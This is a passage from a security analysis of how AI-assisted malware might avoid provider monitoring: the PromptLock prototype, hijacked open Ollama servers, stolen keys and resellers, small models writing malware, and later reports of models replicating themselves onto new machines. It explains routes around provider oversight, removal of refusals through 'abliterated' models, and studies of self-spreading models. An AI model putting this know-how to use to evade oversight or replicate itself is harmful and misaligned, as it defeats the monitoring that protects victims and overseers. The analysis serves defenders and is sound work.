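The prototype therefore used a private model server rather than running the model locally. In *AI Meets Ransomware*, an analysis for the security company SonicWall, Dongaonkar suggests a local version in which one machine in the victim's environment hosts the model for all the others. The program could work that way because it only needs an address to send requests to, but the NYU team did not test it inside a realistic company network.

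### The traffic to a private server

The researchers recorded one run on the simulated company server in detail. Network traffic rose and fell with the requests to the model but stayed below 30 KB per second. This is plausible, since 23,000 tokens are only about 100 KB of text. No one would notice that volume on an office network.

Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* reports that the sample contained three fixed web addresses, two for receiving stolen data and one for the model. Encryption can hide the contents of the malware's requests from defenders monitoring the victim's network, but they can still see the address, the timing and the amount of data.

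Blocking the address has a narrower effect than revoking an API key because it protects only the networks that block it, unless the hosting company also shuts down the server. The attacker can move the model to a new server, but copies of the malware with a fixed address will not connect to it.

If the infected machine must contact the attacker's server anyway, the server could send ready-made code instead. The model's advantage is that, wherever it runs, it can adapt the attack to each victim without a human operator. Raz and colleagues think this would make smaller victims worth attacking.

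The paper reports that processor and disk activity on the victim's machine also stayed low, without the bursts typical of ransomware, and attributes this to the model choosing only a few valuable files. But activity was also low because the model ran on another machine. Running it on the victim's machine would have used gigabytes of memory and kept the processor busy. The measurements may also be incomplete, because the system calls the researchers plotted did not capture the program overwriting files.

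The experiment did not test whether security staff would have caught the attack. The researchers did not include evading EDR, gaining higher privileges or spreading to other machines. The antivirus result does not answer the question either, because the program was new and its file contained no attack code for a signature to match.

The researchers suggest three defences, which are monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoy files that no legitimate user would open, and allowing outbound connections only to trusted AI providers. The first two would work wherever the model runs. The third would stop malware from reaching a model on a private internet server, but not from using one on the infected machine.

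### Could the model have run on the victim's machine?

None of the three simulated victims could have held even the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, in memory. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists a widely used version of it at 12.1 GB, and OpenAI's own file is 13.8 GB. The PC had 8 GB of memory, and the server and the controller had 4 GB each. Either file would also have taken up more than half of the server's 20 GB disk.

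Even the 12.1 GB figure holds only if the software keeps the parameters quantized. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), a study of the model's performance, measured 41.8 GB after the model loaded. That is two bytes for each of the 20.9 billion parameters, so the software had evidently expanded them to 16 bits. An attacker would need to bring suitable software or find it on the victim's machine.

Hortea and colleagues conclude that the gpt-oss models need "server-class hardware", which rules out realistic use inside malware. This is right for gpt-oss-120b, whose 65 GB had to be split across both of the NYU server's GPUs. It is slightly too strong for gpt-oss-20b, which an engineer's workstation with a 24 GB GPU could run comfortably, but it holds for ordinary office computers.

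Another obstacle is getting the model onto the victim's machine, and Splunk considers it infeasible for malware to download a model of about 13 GB. The 12.1 GB version would take at least 16 minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection, which is possible but easy to notice. Splunk thought the choice of such a large model suggested that PromptLock was research rather than a tool for real attacks. It thinks attackers would do better to use a model already on the victim's machine.

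### Splunk's test

Splunk tested the setup imagined in news stories. Its researchers installed Ollama on a Windows 11 virtual machine with 16 GB of memory and eight processor cores, then redirected the sample's requests to that copy instead of the address in the program.

The model responded slowly and some requests timed out, probably because the test machine was too weak, so Splunk's researchers extracted the requests from the program and submitted them by hand. The resulting encryption script worked after minor changes. The test therefore showed that gpt-oss-20b could write usable code on a machine of this size, but not that PromptLock could complete an attack there by itself. In the NYU team's detailed run, which used a GPU server for inference, the program reached the encryption stage after about 75 seconds.

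Splunk collected logs from Windows and Ollama and recorded the network traffic. Its analysis of the Ollama logs flagged three patterns:

- 57 events in which someone appeared to be downloading several models, with a 12% error rate
- 55 events involving unusual repeated startups
- 90 events showing strained resources and slow performance

Splunk interprets these as possible signs of an attack on an organisation's AI systems, but warns that routine software development or inadequate hardware could produce the same patterns. Splunk's own test machine was short of resources, which fits the hardware explanation well. ESET had also found that PromptLock used only one model. At least some of the events may therefore have come from the testing rather than the malware.

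These logs were also on the test machine only because Splunk had moved the model there. In PromptLock's original design, they would be on the attacker's server, out of the defenders' reach. When the model runs on the victim's machine, defenders can collect the logs as evidence. Splunk offers a tool for importing Ollama logs into its security software.

Splunk proposed six detections for PromptLock. One flags a program that deletes at least 100 files of common types, and another flags uploads to an outside server with the command-line tool curl. Like Splunk's detections for LameHug, both work wherever the model runs. The deletion rule suits ransomware that attacks everything it can find, but the NYU prototype picked out a handful of files and encrypted only nine in the detailed run. Decoy files and closer monitoring of sensitive data suit such a selective attack better.

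### What attackers have done since

PromptLock supports the capability part of the escape argument. OpenAI's open-weight models could already handle most steps of a simple ransomware attack in August 2025, the month OpenAI released them, and their refusals did not stop it. The prototype also avoided any provider, but it used a private server, so the victim's defenders could still look for the connection. Splunk struggled to run the model on a 16 GB machine, which suggests that the fully local version was impractical on typical office hardware at the time.

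No attacker deployed PromptLock, so it provides no evidence about what criminals prefer or how long a private model server would stay online once investigators started looking for it. A later case, JadePuffer, comes closer to providing such evidence. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described it as the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, a human chose the victim, supplied the first stolen credentials and set up the infrastructure. The model did the rest, including encrypting a production database, and once fixed a failed login in 31 seconds.

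JadePuffer had a problem similar to gpt-oss-20b's. The victim could not have recovered the data even by paying, because the encryption key was essentially random, and the bitcoin address in the ransom note may have been one the model reproduced from online examples. ITPro does not report whether the model was hosted or private, so it is unclear whether JadePuffer's operator had tried to avoid a provider.

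## Other people's servers: exposed Ollama machines, stolen keys and criminal resellers

PromptLock queried a model on a GPU server that the researchers controlled. An attacker without such a server can use someone else's, because thousands of owners have left machines that run open-weight models exposed to the internet. An attacker can also keep using hosted models and hide behind a stolen key or a reseller. None of these options requires putting a model on the victim's machine, so an attacker considering local inference would have to weigh it against them as well as against an ordinary account.

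### How many servers are open

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Many owners change that setting so that a colleague or another program can connect. Ollama requires no password, so strangers can then use the model unless a firewall blocks them, and the owner pays the electricity or cloud bill.

The most widely quoted count of exposed Ollama servers, 175,108, comes from *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. That is the total number of different hosts found over 293 days of scanning, and 36% of them appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for roughly three quarters of all sightings.

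In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted exposed Ollama servers each day from February 2025 to February 2026 by scanning every public IPv4 address (the older kind of internet address) on Ollama's usual port. They asked each server that answered for its software version and list of installed models, but sent no prompts. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, but an average of 13,254 a day and 16,059 on the last day. The scan missed servers on unusual ports, and a server that changed its address counted more than once in the yearly total.

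Other counts vary widely. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites nearly 20,000 servers from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The security company Rapid7 found only 7,675 on 10 November 2026, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). Rapid7's count is probably lower more because of a different method than because owners closed their servers. Rapid7 found more servers in Germany than in China, but China's share was three times Germany's in Xu and colleagues' data, so the two scans evidently did not reach the same machines.

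At the other extreme, The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that a security flaw probably affects over 300,000 servers. The daily counts matter most for an attacker looking for a server today, and they suggest roughly 8,000 to 20,000.

Rapid7 found signs that strangers had already accessed 55% of these servers. Most of these signs were entries that a visitor appeared to have added to the model list. The real share is probably higher, because someone who only sends prompts leaves no such entry.

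### What the servers can run

SentinelLABS found that models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, present on 26% of hosts, and smaller ones were nearly as common. Most were quantized to 4 bits, which reduces a model of that size to 4 to 7 GB. SentinelLABS did not measure the hardware directly, but these sizes suggest that the models ran on ordinary computers and modest GPUs. By one classification, about a third of the hosts were with the largest cloud companies and another third were on home or telecom networks.

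The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data was much smaller, a 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 that about 6,400 servers a day listed by January 2026. It is almost certainly too weak to help with an attack, but more useful models were also available. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which PromptLock used, appeared in the servers' lists about 1,600 times a day on average after their release in August 2025. Some servers may have listed more than one version, but an attacker could still have found hundreds of servers with at least one.

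Refusals are a small obstacle because an open Ollama server also lets visitors install models. In the OllamaDrama study, visitors made 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse.

Some exposed hardware is powerful. Intezer found open image-generation servers with a combined 4.3 TB of GPU memory, some of it on data-centre cards. These servers did not run Ollama, but they show that owners of expensive machines also leave them exposed.

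### What visitors asked for

Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark set up four honeypots, decoys that record what visitors do. The honeypots imitated Ollama, including its delays, without running a model. Two gave fixed answers, while the other two tracked each visitor's session and could do sums or repeat a phrase. The researchers put one of each kind with a cloud company in Frankfurt and the other two on a university network.

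From 29 June to 20 September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. About 79% only asked for information such as the software version or the installed models. Another 19% asked for inference, and more than half of those requests were simple sums. Other visitors asked the model to repeat a number, reverse a random string or say hello. These requests are an easy way to check that a real model is answering.

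Few of the prompts were openly malicious. The researchers counted 19 toxic ones, such as requests for drug recipes, and saw nobody use a decoy to attack a third party. Some visitors attacked the server itself, for example by trying to read stored passwords or install cryptocurrency-mining software. The malicious share of all the traffic is hard to determine, because legitimate research scanners and criminals' scanners send the same opening queries.

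The decoys may partly explain the lack of serious work. An attacker who tests a server and gets a wrong answer has no reason to return with a real task. Visitors sent 1,536 requests to reverse a string, a test that even the better decoys were apparently not built to pass.

Another 172 requests told the model to pretend to be a specific, more capable model, possibly because a reseller wanted to pass off a free model as an expensive one.

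### Attack tools that borrow a model

Security companies' honeypots have caught more serious use. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack tool that used an open Ollama server monitored by Sysdig, the company that reported JadePuffer. The tool ran for about eight and a half hours starting on 12 June 2026 and returned two days later. It relied on the model at every stage, from identifying a target's software to finding passwords after a break-in. All the targets were practice machines on private networks, and the developer kept revising the tool as it ran. Clark says the developer's intention is unclear and could be legitimate, although using someone else's server without permission is not legitimate.

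Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three more operators who connected hacking agents or similar tools to its honeypots in spring 2026. One directed an agent at a real French auction site, but Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. By October, attackers had built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026).

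Attackers who use someone else's server can reveal a lot to whoever runs it. These servers keep no memory between requests, so an agent harness has to send its instructions, its list of tools and the conversation so far every time. Sysdig was able to reconstruct the whole design of the attack tool from these requests. One of Zenity's visitors also leaked a GitHub username, which probably belonged to its operator.

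An ordinary owner would learn much less. Clark points out that someone who has left a server open by mistake is not watching it, and would notice only an open port and a heavier load. But an attacker can't easily tell a careless owner from a security researcher.

In the Sysdig and Zenity cases, the requests came from the attackers' own tools, not from malware on a victim's machine. The cases are good evidence that attackers will use other people's servers for their own sessions, but weaker evidence that malware will do the same.

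### Keys, free services and resellers

Intezer compares five ways to obtain inference without paying a provider in the normal way: criminal AI services, middlemen who accept cryptocurrency, free hosted services, leaked keys and open servers. It scores each from 0 to 5 on several measures. Open servers get 5 for cost, usage limits and lack of refusals, but 3 for model capability. Accounts bought through middlemen get 5 for capability and 2 for lack of refusals. The scores are Intezer's own judgements. It concludes that open servers are the most durable option.

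Intezer tested 647 leaked keys that it found in files on VirusTotal, and about 99.5% no longer worked. It suspects that providers search VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them. Freshly stolen keys can last longer, and in the case Anthropic reported, criminals used one for three weeks.

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in keys, many of them taken from poorly secured AI software. In March 2026, criminals tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that connects an organisation's software to several AI providers. Google thinks the tampering could have exposed many keys.

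Several free hosted services can be used with just a throwaway email address, and a few accept requests without any account. Malware that uses a keyless service contains no key for defenders to revoke. The provider still receives the prompts and can limit or block the IP addresses that send them.

Criminal resellers put another party between the attacker and the provider. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the sellers of Xanthorox, a supposedly self-hosted service, had connected Gemini and other commercial models to a set of open-source tools, and customers had no easy way to check where their requests went. Google says that attackers struggle to develop their own models, so other supposedly independent services may well work the same way.

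A provider may not be able to tell which of a reseller's customers wrote a prompt. But the reseller sends many criminals' requests through a few accounts. Those accounts may be easier to notice, and banning them disrupts all the customers at once.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a reseller that hijacks exposed AI servers. One group of machines scans the internet for them, another tests what they can do, and a marketplace sells access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. The tests came on average two to eight hours after public scanning activity.

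Honeypots run by Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. That count is a poor measure of the marketplace's size, because by late January a separate campaign accounted for 60% of the traffic.

### Who can still see the requests

Requests sent to an open server can still reach a provider. Some servers are gateways that forward requests to companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic with the owner's key. Intezer found that about 24% of exposed servers running LocalAI, a program similar to Ollama, worked this way. Ollama can also forward requests to cloud-hosted models, and about 17% of the inference requests in the OllamaDrama study specified a cloud-hosted model.

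The last column of this table applies when malware on the victim's machine sends the requests directly.

| Route | What the model's provider sees | What others outside the victim's network see | What the victim's network shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free or keyless hosted service | The prompts and a network address, but little about who sent them | Usually nothing | A connection to an AI service |
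| Stolen key | The prompts, under the key owner's name | The key's owner sees the usage and the bill | A connection to an AI service |
| Criminal reseller | The prompts, under the reseller's accounts, if the model is a commercial one | The reseller can see everything | A connection to the reseller |
| Open server running its own model | Nothing | The server's owner can see everything, but may not look | A connection to an unfamiliar address, and usually the prompts |
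| Open gateway to a hosted model | The prompts, under the gateway owner's name | The gateway's owner can see everything, but may not look | A connection to an unfamiliar address, and often the prompts |
| Local inference | Nothing | Nothing | No outside connection to a model, though the infected machine has to do the work |

Ollama sends prompts and answers unencrypted unless the server's owner adds encryption, so defenders who monitor the victim's network can read them. A hosted service's encryption would normally hide them.

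An operator who connects to an open server from their own computer avoids this problem, because the victim's network carries only the attack. If the server's owner isn't looking either, the only person who might see the requests is another intruder. The Hacker News reports that the flaw disclosed in May 2026 could let an outsider read an Ollama server's memory, including other users' conversations.

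### How long a borrowed server lasts

Half of the addresses in Xu and colleagues' study answered on five days or fewer, but the average was about 32 days, and one in ten answered on at least 90. An attacker choosing from a single day's list would usually find a server that answers on more than five days, because long-lived servers make up a larger share of that list than of all the addresses in the study. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable servers that were available 87% of the time on average.

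An available server may still be slow. Elzer and colleagues added more than 50 seconds to their decoys' response time when a visitor requested a model not already in memory, to imitate a real server loading it. Owners can also delete the model or use the machine for something else.

Defenders can block a borrowed server's address just as they block a command-and-control address. Malware could store many addresses, but defenders could extract them from a sample, as with LameHug's keys. If the malware instead connects through the attacker's own relay, the attacker can replace lost servers without changing the malware, but defenders can block the relay.

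Shutting down the borrowed server is harder because its owner is usually innocent and may be difficult to identify. Hosting companies are in the best position to help. Ten of them accounted for 47% of the daily sightings in Xu and colleagues' data, and the researchers suggest that such companies look for open servers and warn their customers. Warning customers once would not achieve much, because about 775 new addresses appeared every day.

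### Borrowed or local?

For an operator's own sessions, using someone else's open server is clearly an easier way to escape provider-side monitoring than running a model on the victim's machine, which would add work and risk for little benefit. An open server costs the operator nothing, leaves no payment trail, and can often run a model several times larger than the 1.5 billion parameters that Hortea and colleagues considered for malware. An operator who needs the strongest models can use stolen keys or a reseller, but then the provider sees the prompts again.

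The choice is less clear for malware that queries a model at runtime. Using someone else's server keeps the malware small and avoids slowing the victim's computer, but defenders may notice the connection. Most malware has to contact its operators anyway, if only to deliver stolen files, so one more connection often adds little risk. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, connected to both a model and its operators.

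Contrary to the escape argument, attackers who want to avoid providers will therefore not necessarily move to local inference. Local inference does suit malware that must run unattended for months, and it has a clear advantage where the victim's network blocks outside connections, as some industrial networks do. On such networks, the attacker can use only a model that the victim's own machines can run.

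## Models carried or downloaded by the malware: what small models can do

If an attacker wants a model on the victim's machine but can't count on finding one there, the malware has to carry the model among its own files or download it after the break-in. This is the most literal version of the escape argument. It requires a small model, so it depends on how much small models can do and whether they do anything for the attacker that ordinary code would not.

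### How big the delivery is

Malware files are usually small. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects internet traffic, has described a 2.6 MB cryptocurrency miner and a 21 MB proxy (a program that relays other people's traffic). CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries four hosted models, is 16.4 MB. An 8-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits takes up 4 GB, about 240 times as much as CLOSEDQUORUM, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one takes up 750 MB, about 46 times as much.

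The time needed to download a file is

seconds = size in gigabytes × 8,000 ÷ connection speed in megabits per second

On a 100-megabit connection that the malware has to itself, a 4 GB model takes 5 minutes 20 seconds to download. The 1.5-billion-parameter model takes one minute, and CLOSEDQUORUM takes about a second. If 50 infected computers in an office each downloaded the 4 GB model, the 200 GB total would fill a one-gigabit office connection for 27 minutes.

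A model is too large to arrive as an email attachment, as LameHug did, because mail systems typically reject attachments over a few tens of megabytes. Instead, a small program has to get in first and download the model. On a network with no internet access, where a local model would be most useful, the malware can't download it, so the model has to come in with the malware, for example on a USB drive.

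### Who can see the download

Malware can most easily get a model from a public hub such as Hugging Face. To send the file, the hub needs the machine's network address and the file's name. It never receives the prompts, because the model processes them on the victim's machine.

The hub therefore has much less power than a provider. Its only chance to intervene is when the malware requests the model, and that request looks like those of the many developers who download the same file. Removing the file prevents future downloads but doesn't disable a copy the victim's machine already has.

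The victim's defenders are in a better position, because they can normally see which site even an encrypted download came from and how much data arrived. The size of a four-gigabyte download wouldn't stand out, since a film or a large software update can be as big, but its source might, because few accountants download anything from a model hub. Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, a review by a threat intelligence company, advises organisations to block unapproved AI services and model hubs. That is easy in an office where nobody develops AI, but harder in a software company, where such downloads may be routine.

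An attacker can avoid the hub by hosting the model on a private server. Defenders then see gigabytes arriving from an unfamiliar address, and the server has to send 4 TB for every thousand victims.

The model file is also easy to recognise on disk. Unmodified copies of a published model are identical, so security software can match them against a list of known files, as it does with malware. But a match is weak evidence of an attack, because many people keep the same file on their computers for legitimate work.

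### What the smallest models can write

Hortea and colleagues, who considered malware with an embedded model, tested seven open-weight models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They asked the models to write two programs that an intruder might want: one that lists the files in a folder and all its subfolders, and a backdoor that lets an outsider connect to the machine. The models had to write each program in Python, which is very common in training data, and in Lua, a less common language that some malware uses.

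The researchers worded each task in three ways. A basic prompt asked for the program, a constrained prompt also restricted which software libraries the program could use, and an algorithmic prompt spelled out the method step by step. They also tried adding worked examples to the prompts or telling the model to reason first. An automatic checker ran the resulting programs, so only code that worked counted as a success.

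For each prompt, a model wrote ten programs. The researchers then calculated the chance that five of the ten, picked at random, would include at least one that worked. If *c* of the ten programs work, the formula is

chance of success within five tries = 1 − C(10 − *c*, 5) ÷ C(10, 5)

where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from *n*. With two working programs, the result is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or 78%. With six or more it is 100%, because there are no longer five failures to choose. A model can therefore score 100% while four in ten of its programs fail.

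The largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, belongs to the same family as the one LameHug used. Its success rates within five tries were:

| Task | Basic prompt | Basic prompt with worked examples | Method spelled out | Method spelled out, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files, Python | 72% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| List files, Lua | 30% | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| Backdoor, Python | 5% | 0% | 43% | 100% |
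| Backdoor, Lua | 0% | 0% | 90% | 99% |

Worked examples alone brought the model to 100% on listing files in Python. In the other three cases, it became reliable only when the prompt spelled out the method.

The model succeeded much less often on the first try. With a basic prompt, its first attempt at listing files in Python worked 18% of the time. Even with the method spelled out, its first attempt at the Python backdoor worked 12% of the time.

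Models with fewer than 300 million parameters had success rates at or near zero throughout. They included the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2, the most common model on open Ollama servers. Two slightly larger models, with 360 million and 500 million parameters, could often list files in Python when the request was simple, but they did worse with longer instructions. Spelling out the method lowered the 500-million-parameter model's success rate on that task from 81% to 20%.

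Restricting the libraries cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate at listing files in Python, with no worked examples, from 72% to zero. Real malware may need such restrictions in its prompts because it has to work with whatever software is on the victim's machine.

Hortea and colleagues also let the models see the error messages from failed programs and try again, up to ten times. The largest model often corrected itself, while the smaller ones gained little. Retrying would help malware that can wait, but it would also produce a cycle of writing, running, failing and rewriting code, which the researchers suggest defenders look for.

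They ran the models on a server GPU without quantizing them. At 16 bits per parameter, the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up 3 GB rather than 750 MB, and nobody has shown that the 750 MB version would score as well on these tasks. The researchers conclude that models this small are still too unreliable to replace handwritten malware code and too demanding for widespread use.

### What the model adds if the prompt supplies the method

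If an attacker can spell out the method, provide worked examples and write the tests, they have already done most of the programming. A finished program that lists files is only a few lines of Python, runs almost instantly, works every time and doesn't need a model.

Attackers may still want a model to write those lines, but the model can do that before the attack. They can use a much larger model on their own computers, test its code and fix the mistakes. They can then send the victim a few kilobytes of working code instead of gigabytes of model. If the prompt is fixed, they have little reason to wait until the malware is running to get the model's output.

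The best reason for malware to generate code on the infected machine is that the code can then differ from machine to machine, which makes it harder to catch with a signature. But the stored prompts and the model file would be the same on every machine, and the generated programs would still have to open the same folders or accept the same kind of connection. Defenders could use these to detect the malware.

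More varied code may also be less reliable. Hortea and colleagues used a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more predictable, partly to keep the code well formed. They did not test whether the programs would evade security software.

A model could be more useful when the malware encounters something its programmer did not foresee, such as unfamiliar software or an unusual way of storing files, because fixed code may fail there. Neither of the two tasks tested this, because the researchers knew in advance what a correct program had to do and wrote the tests accordingly.

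### Larger models trained on malware

*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models of 7 to 9 billion parameters write scripts for PowerShell, a command language built into Windows that attackers often use. Off-the-shelf models did poorly in early trials, so the researchers fine-tuned them, training them further on examples of the task. The dataset contained 817 real malware scripts and 1,127 single-line attack commands, with some of each kept for testing.

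In one of the study's scenarios, an attacker with limited computing power might embed the model in malware and run it on the victim's machine. For this scenario, the researchers quantized the models to 4 bits, which reduces their size to roughly 3.5 to 4.5 GB.

To judge a generated script, they ran it on a virtual Windows machine and ran the real malware it was supposed to reproduce on another. They recorded what each script did and checked the records against about 200 public detection rules. The strictest measure of success was how often both scripts triggered exactly the same rules:

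| Model | Exact matches at 16 bits | Exact matches at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 48.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7.6 billion | 46.6% | 39.2% |
| Yi-Coder, 9 billion | 41.3% | 40.2% |
| A model the researchers do not name, 7 billion | 30.8% | 32.0% |

Quantization reduced the best model's exact matches by about a quarter. Yi-Coder had nearly as many exact matches after quantization but made more basic errors. The share of its scripts without PowerShell syntax errors fell from 85% to 69%.

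Many of the scripts that didn't match the original exactly were close to it, and at 16 bits the typical generated script differed by a single rule. Models of this size can therefore write realistic malware, and an attacker can train one to do so without a provider seeing the project.

However, the prompts again included the method, as step-by-step descriptions based on the original malware. They averaged 105 tokens for 396 tokens of code, so the models saved a good deal of typing, but someone still had to plan the attack. An attacker with such a description could generate the script in advance and send only that, at a couple of kilobytes.

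The study also provides little evidence about running the model on a victim's computer. The researchers generated the scripts on data-centre GPUs and switched off the security software on the machines that ran them, assuming the attacker had already got past it. Their measure of success is fairly reassuring for defenders. A script counted as matching its original if it triggered the same public detection rules, so defenders who already use those rules could detect both.

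### Letting a small model choose the next step

Writing code to a specification is the part of an attack that is easiest to do in advance. A model on the victim's machine would be more valuable if it could choose its next step based on what it finds there.

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, University of Virginia, 2026) tested this ability in an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers wanted to know whether a small model could replace the human operator of a remote access trojan, a type of malware that lets the operator control a machine from elsewhere. They did not build a trojan, but gave the model the kind of information and control it would have inside one.

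The target was Metasploitable2, a practice machine with many deliberate security holes. An ordinary control program scanned it, listed the services that accepted connections and ranked them by how promising they looked. The model then chose a tool and a command, and the program checked the command, ran it and gave the model the result. This repeated until the model got in or ran out of attempts. Each service counted as one task, which the model completed if it gained the ability to run commands on the target.

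The model completed 6 of 55 tasks (10.9%) over three runs of about four minutes each. It broke into the same two services in every run and failed at all the others. One gives a command prompt to anyone who connects, and the other is a file-transfer server. In both cases, the scan pointed to one obvious action.

When the model had to work out the next step itself, it invented commands, chose the wrong tools and treated failures as progress. The control program could report that an approach had failed, but the model often tried the same command again with slightly different wording.

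You et al. acknowledge that they never ran the control program on its own. It had already ranked the open command prompt first, so a few fixed rules might have achieved both successes without the model.

The model may also have reproduced memorized solutions. People have used Metasploitable to teach hacking since 2010, and the training data may well have included some of the many step-by-step solutions online.

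Because the model ran on the attacker's side, the experiment provides no evidence about how it would perform on a victim's computer or whether anyone would notice it there. The paper reports that the control program used less than 50 MB of memory and less than 1% of the processor, but these figures don't include the model, and the researchers warn against taking them as evidence of stealth.

A better model or better software around it might do much more. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes a worm that used a GPU-hosted model and a more elaborate agent harness to break into an average of 23 of the 33 machines on a test network.

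### Is one success in ten enough?

You et al. argue that a one-in-ten success rate would be poor for a paid human but may be good enough for software that costs almost nothing to rerun. They expect the harm to fall mainly on small businesses, schools and local governments, which often lack the monitoring to catch a clumsy attacker.

If every attempt had an independent 10.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.891²⁰, or about 90%.

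But the attempts in the experiment were not independent, because the model succeeded at the same two services and failed at the rest every time. Another hundred runs would probably have produced 200 more successes against those two services and few or none against the others.

Trying many different machines would work better, because some will have an equally obvious weakness. But an attacker can find those machines with a conventional scanner and break into them with a short script, which is faster and more reliable than running a 4 GB model. Repeated attempts favour the model only if it sometimes succeeds where the script always fails, and the experiment contains no example of this.

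Each failed attempt may also alert somebody. If each attempt has a 2% chance of triggering an alarm, for example, 20 attempts have a 33% chance of triggering at least one. The control program easily spotted the model's repeated commands and dead ends, and You and colleagues think defenders' software could look for the same patterns. This risk mostly disappears on a network that nobody monitors, but simpler malware also does well there.

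Small models may be more useful for jobs where mistakes matter less than they do in breaking into a machine. One example is picking out documents that look valuable, since an attacker who missed a third of them would still have plenty to steal. Keyword searches can do some of this, but a language model can recognise a sensitive contract that contains none of the expected words. The attacker could also copy the documents first and sort them elsewhere, so sorting them on the victim's machine is mainly useful when there is too much data to copy without being noticed.

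### Models that copy themselves

A model that could install itself on new machines would solve the attacker's delivery problem. Anthropic studied this possibility in a report dated 12 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B could set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from small hobbyist boards to data-centre chips.

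Spreading across a network was harder. In four of five trials, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on all eight machines in a simplified test network. No other open-weight model in the test completed the steps needed to spread without GLM-5.2's help. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could manage the individual steps but struggled to complete all of them in order.

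Speed was another problem. Anthropic ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, which together generated 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on a new host, while conventional malware can start working within seconds.

The long wait is largely due to the TV boxes. The estimate implies that the setup takes roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. The model uses about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, or 2 GB at 4 bits, so a laptop with 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth and enough memory to hold the whole model could generate at most 50 tokens per second. The laptop might finish the setup in 35 to 70 minutes. That is much faster than on the TV boxes, but a fixed installation script would still be far quicker on any type of machine its programmer had anticipated.

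Anthropic projects that a model in the 30-billion-parameter class could become capable of replicating itself by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, found that a model of about this size could already carry out part of this process. In its tests, Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single data-centre GPU, broke into vulnerable machines and installed copies of itself in 33% of attempts.

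Larger models have improved quickly at this task. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert notes that the success rate of Anthropic's frontier models rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months. Small models may well improve similarly.

Even then, a 30-billion-parameter model would take up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It would take 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second and leave almost no memory free on a typical 16 GB office laptop. Anthropic's forecast is therefore more worrying for workstations and servers than for ordinary laptops. To run on a laptop without disrupting it, a model would need to do the same work with perhaps 8 billion parameters.

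### Have criminals done it?

In a review of cases up to November 2025, Recorded Future found no confirmed malware that brings its own model and runs it on victims' machines. As of 6 December 2026, brief web and news searches found no confirmed case since then, though they can't rule one out.

The Chinese espionage group UNC6508 comes closest, but it installs its models on victims' cloud systems, which can have far more computing power than a laptop. This suggests attackers are willing to deliver a model when the victim has suitable hardware.

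Criminals who sell malware seem to prefer hosted models. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes VOLTA-AUTODOXER, a program that steals passwords, payment cards and personal details. Cisco Talos analysed it and found signs that its developer built it for resale. The program sends a summary of each victim's data to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, and requests a list of the victim's most valuable assets. It uses Claude by default and tries two other models if Claude refuses.

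One of the two, Kimi K2, is an open-weight model, but with about a trillion parameters it is far too big for a victim's PC. If the buyer doesn't supply an API key, VOLTA-AUTODOXER skips the AI analysis and sends the stolen data anyway, so the developer had little need for a local model. Criminals who lost access to the provider would lose a convenient summary, but they could still produce one later from the stolen data.

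The absence of known cases is fairly good evidence that malware with its own model is rare, since an analyst would be unlikely to overlook a model of several hundred megabytes. It is weaker evidence about the future, because both small models and ordinary computers are improving. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) attributes malware's dependence on remote APIs to the size of language models. Attackers can avoid having to deliver a model if a software company such as Google or Microsoft has already put a small one on the victim's computer.

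## Models already on the victim's machine: Copilot+ PCs, Ollama installations and Chrome

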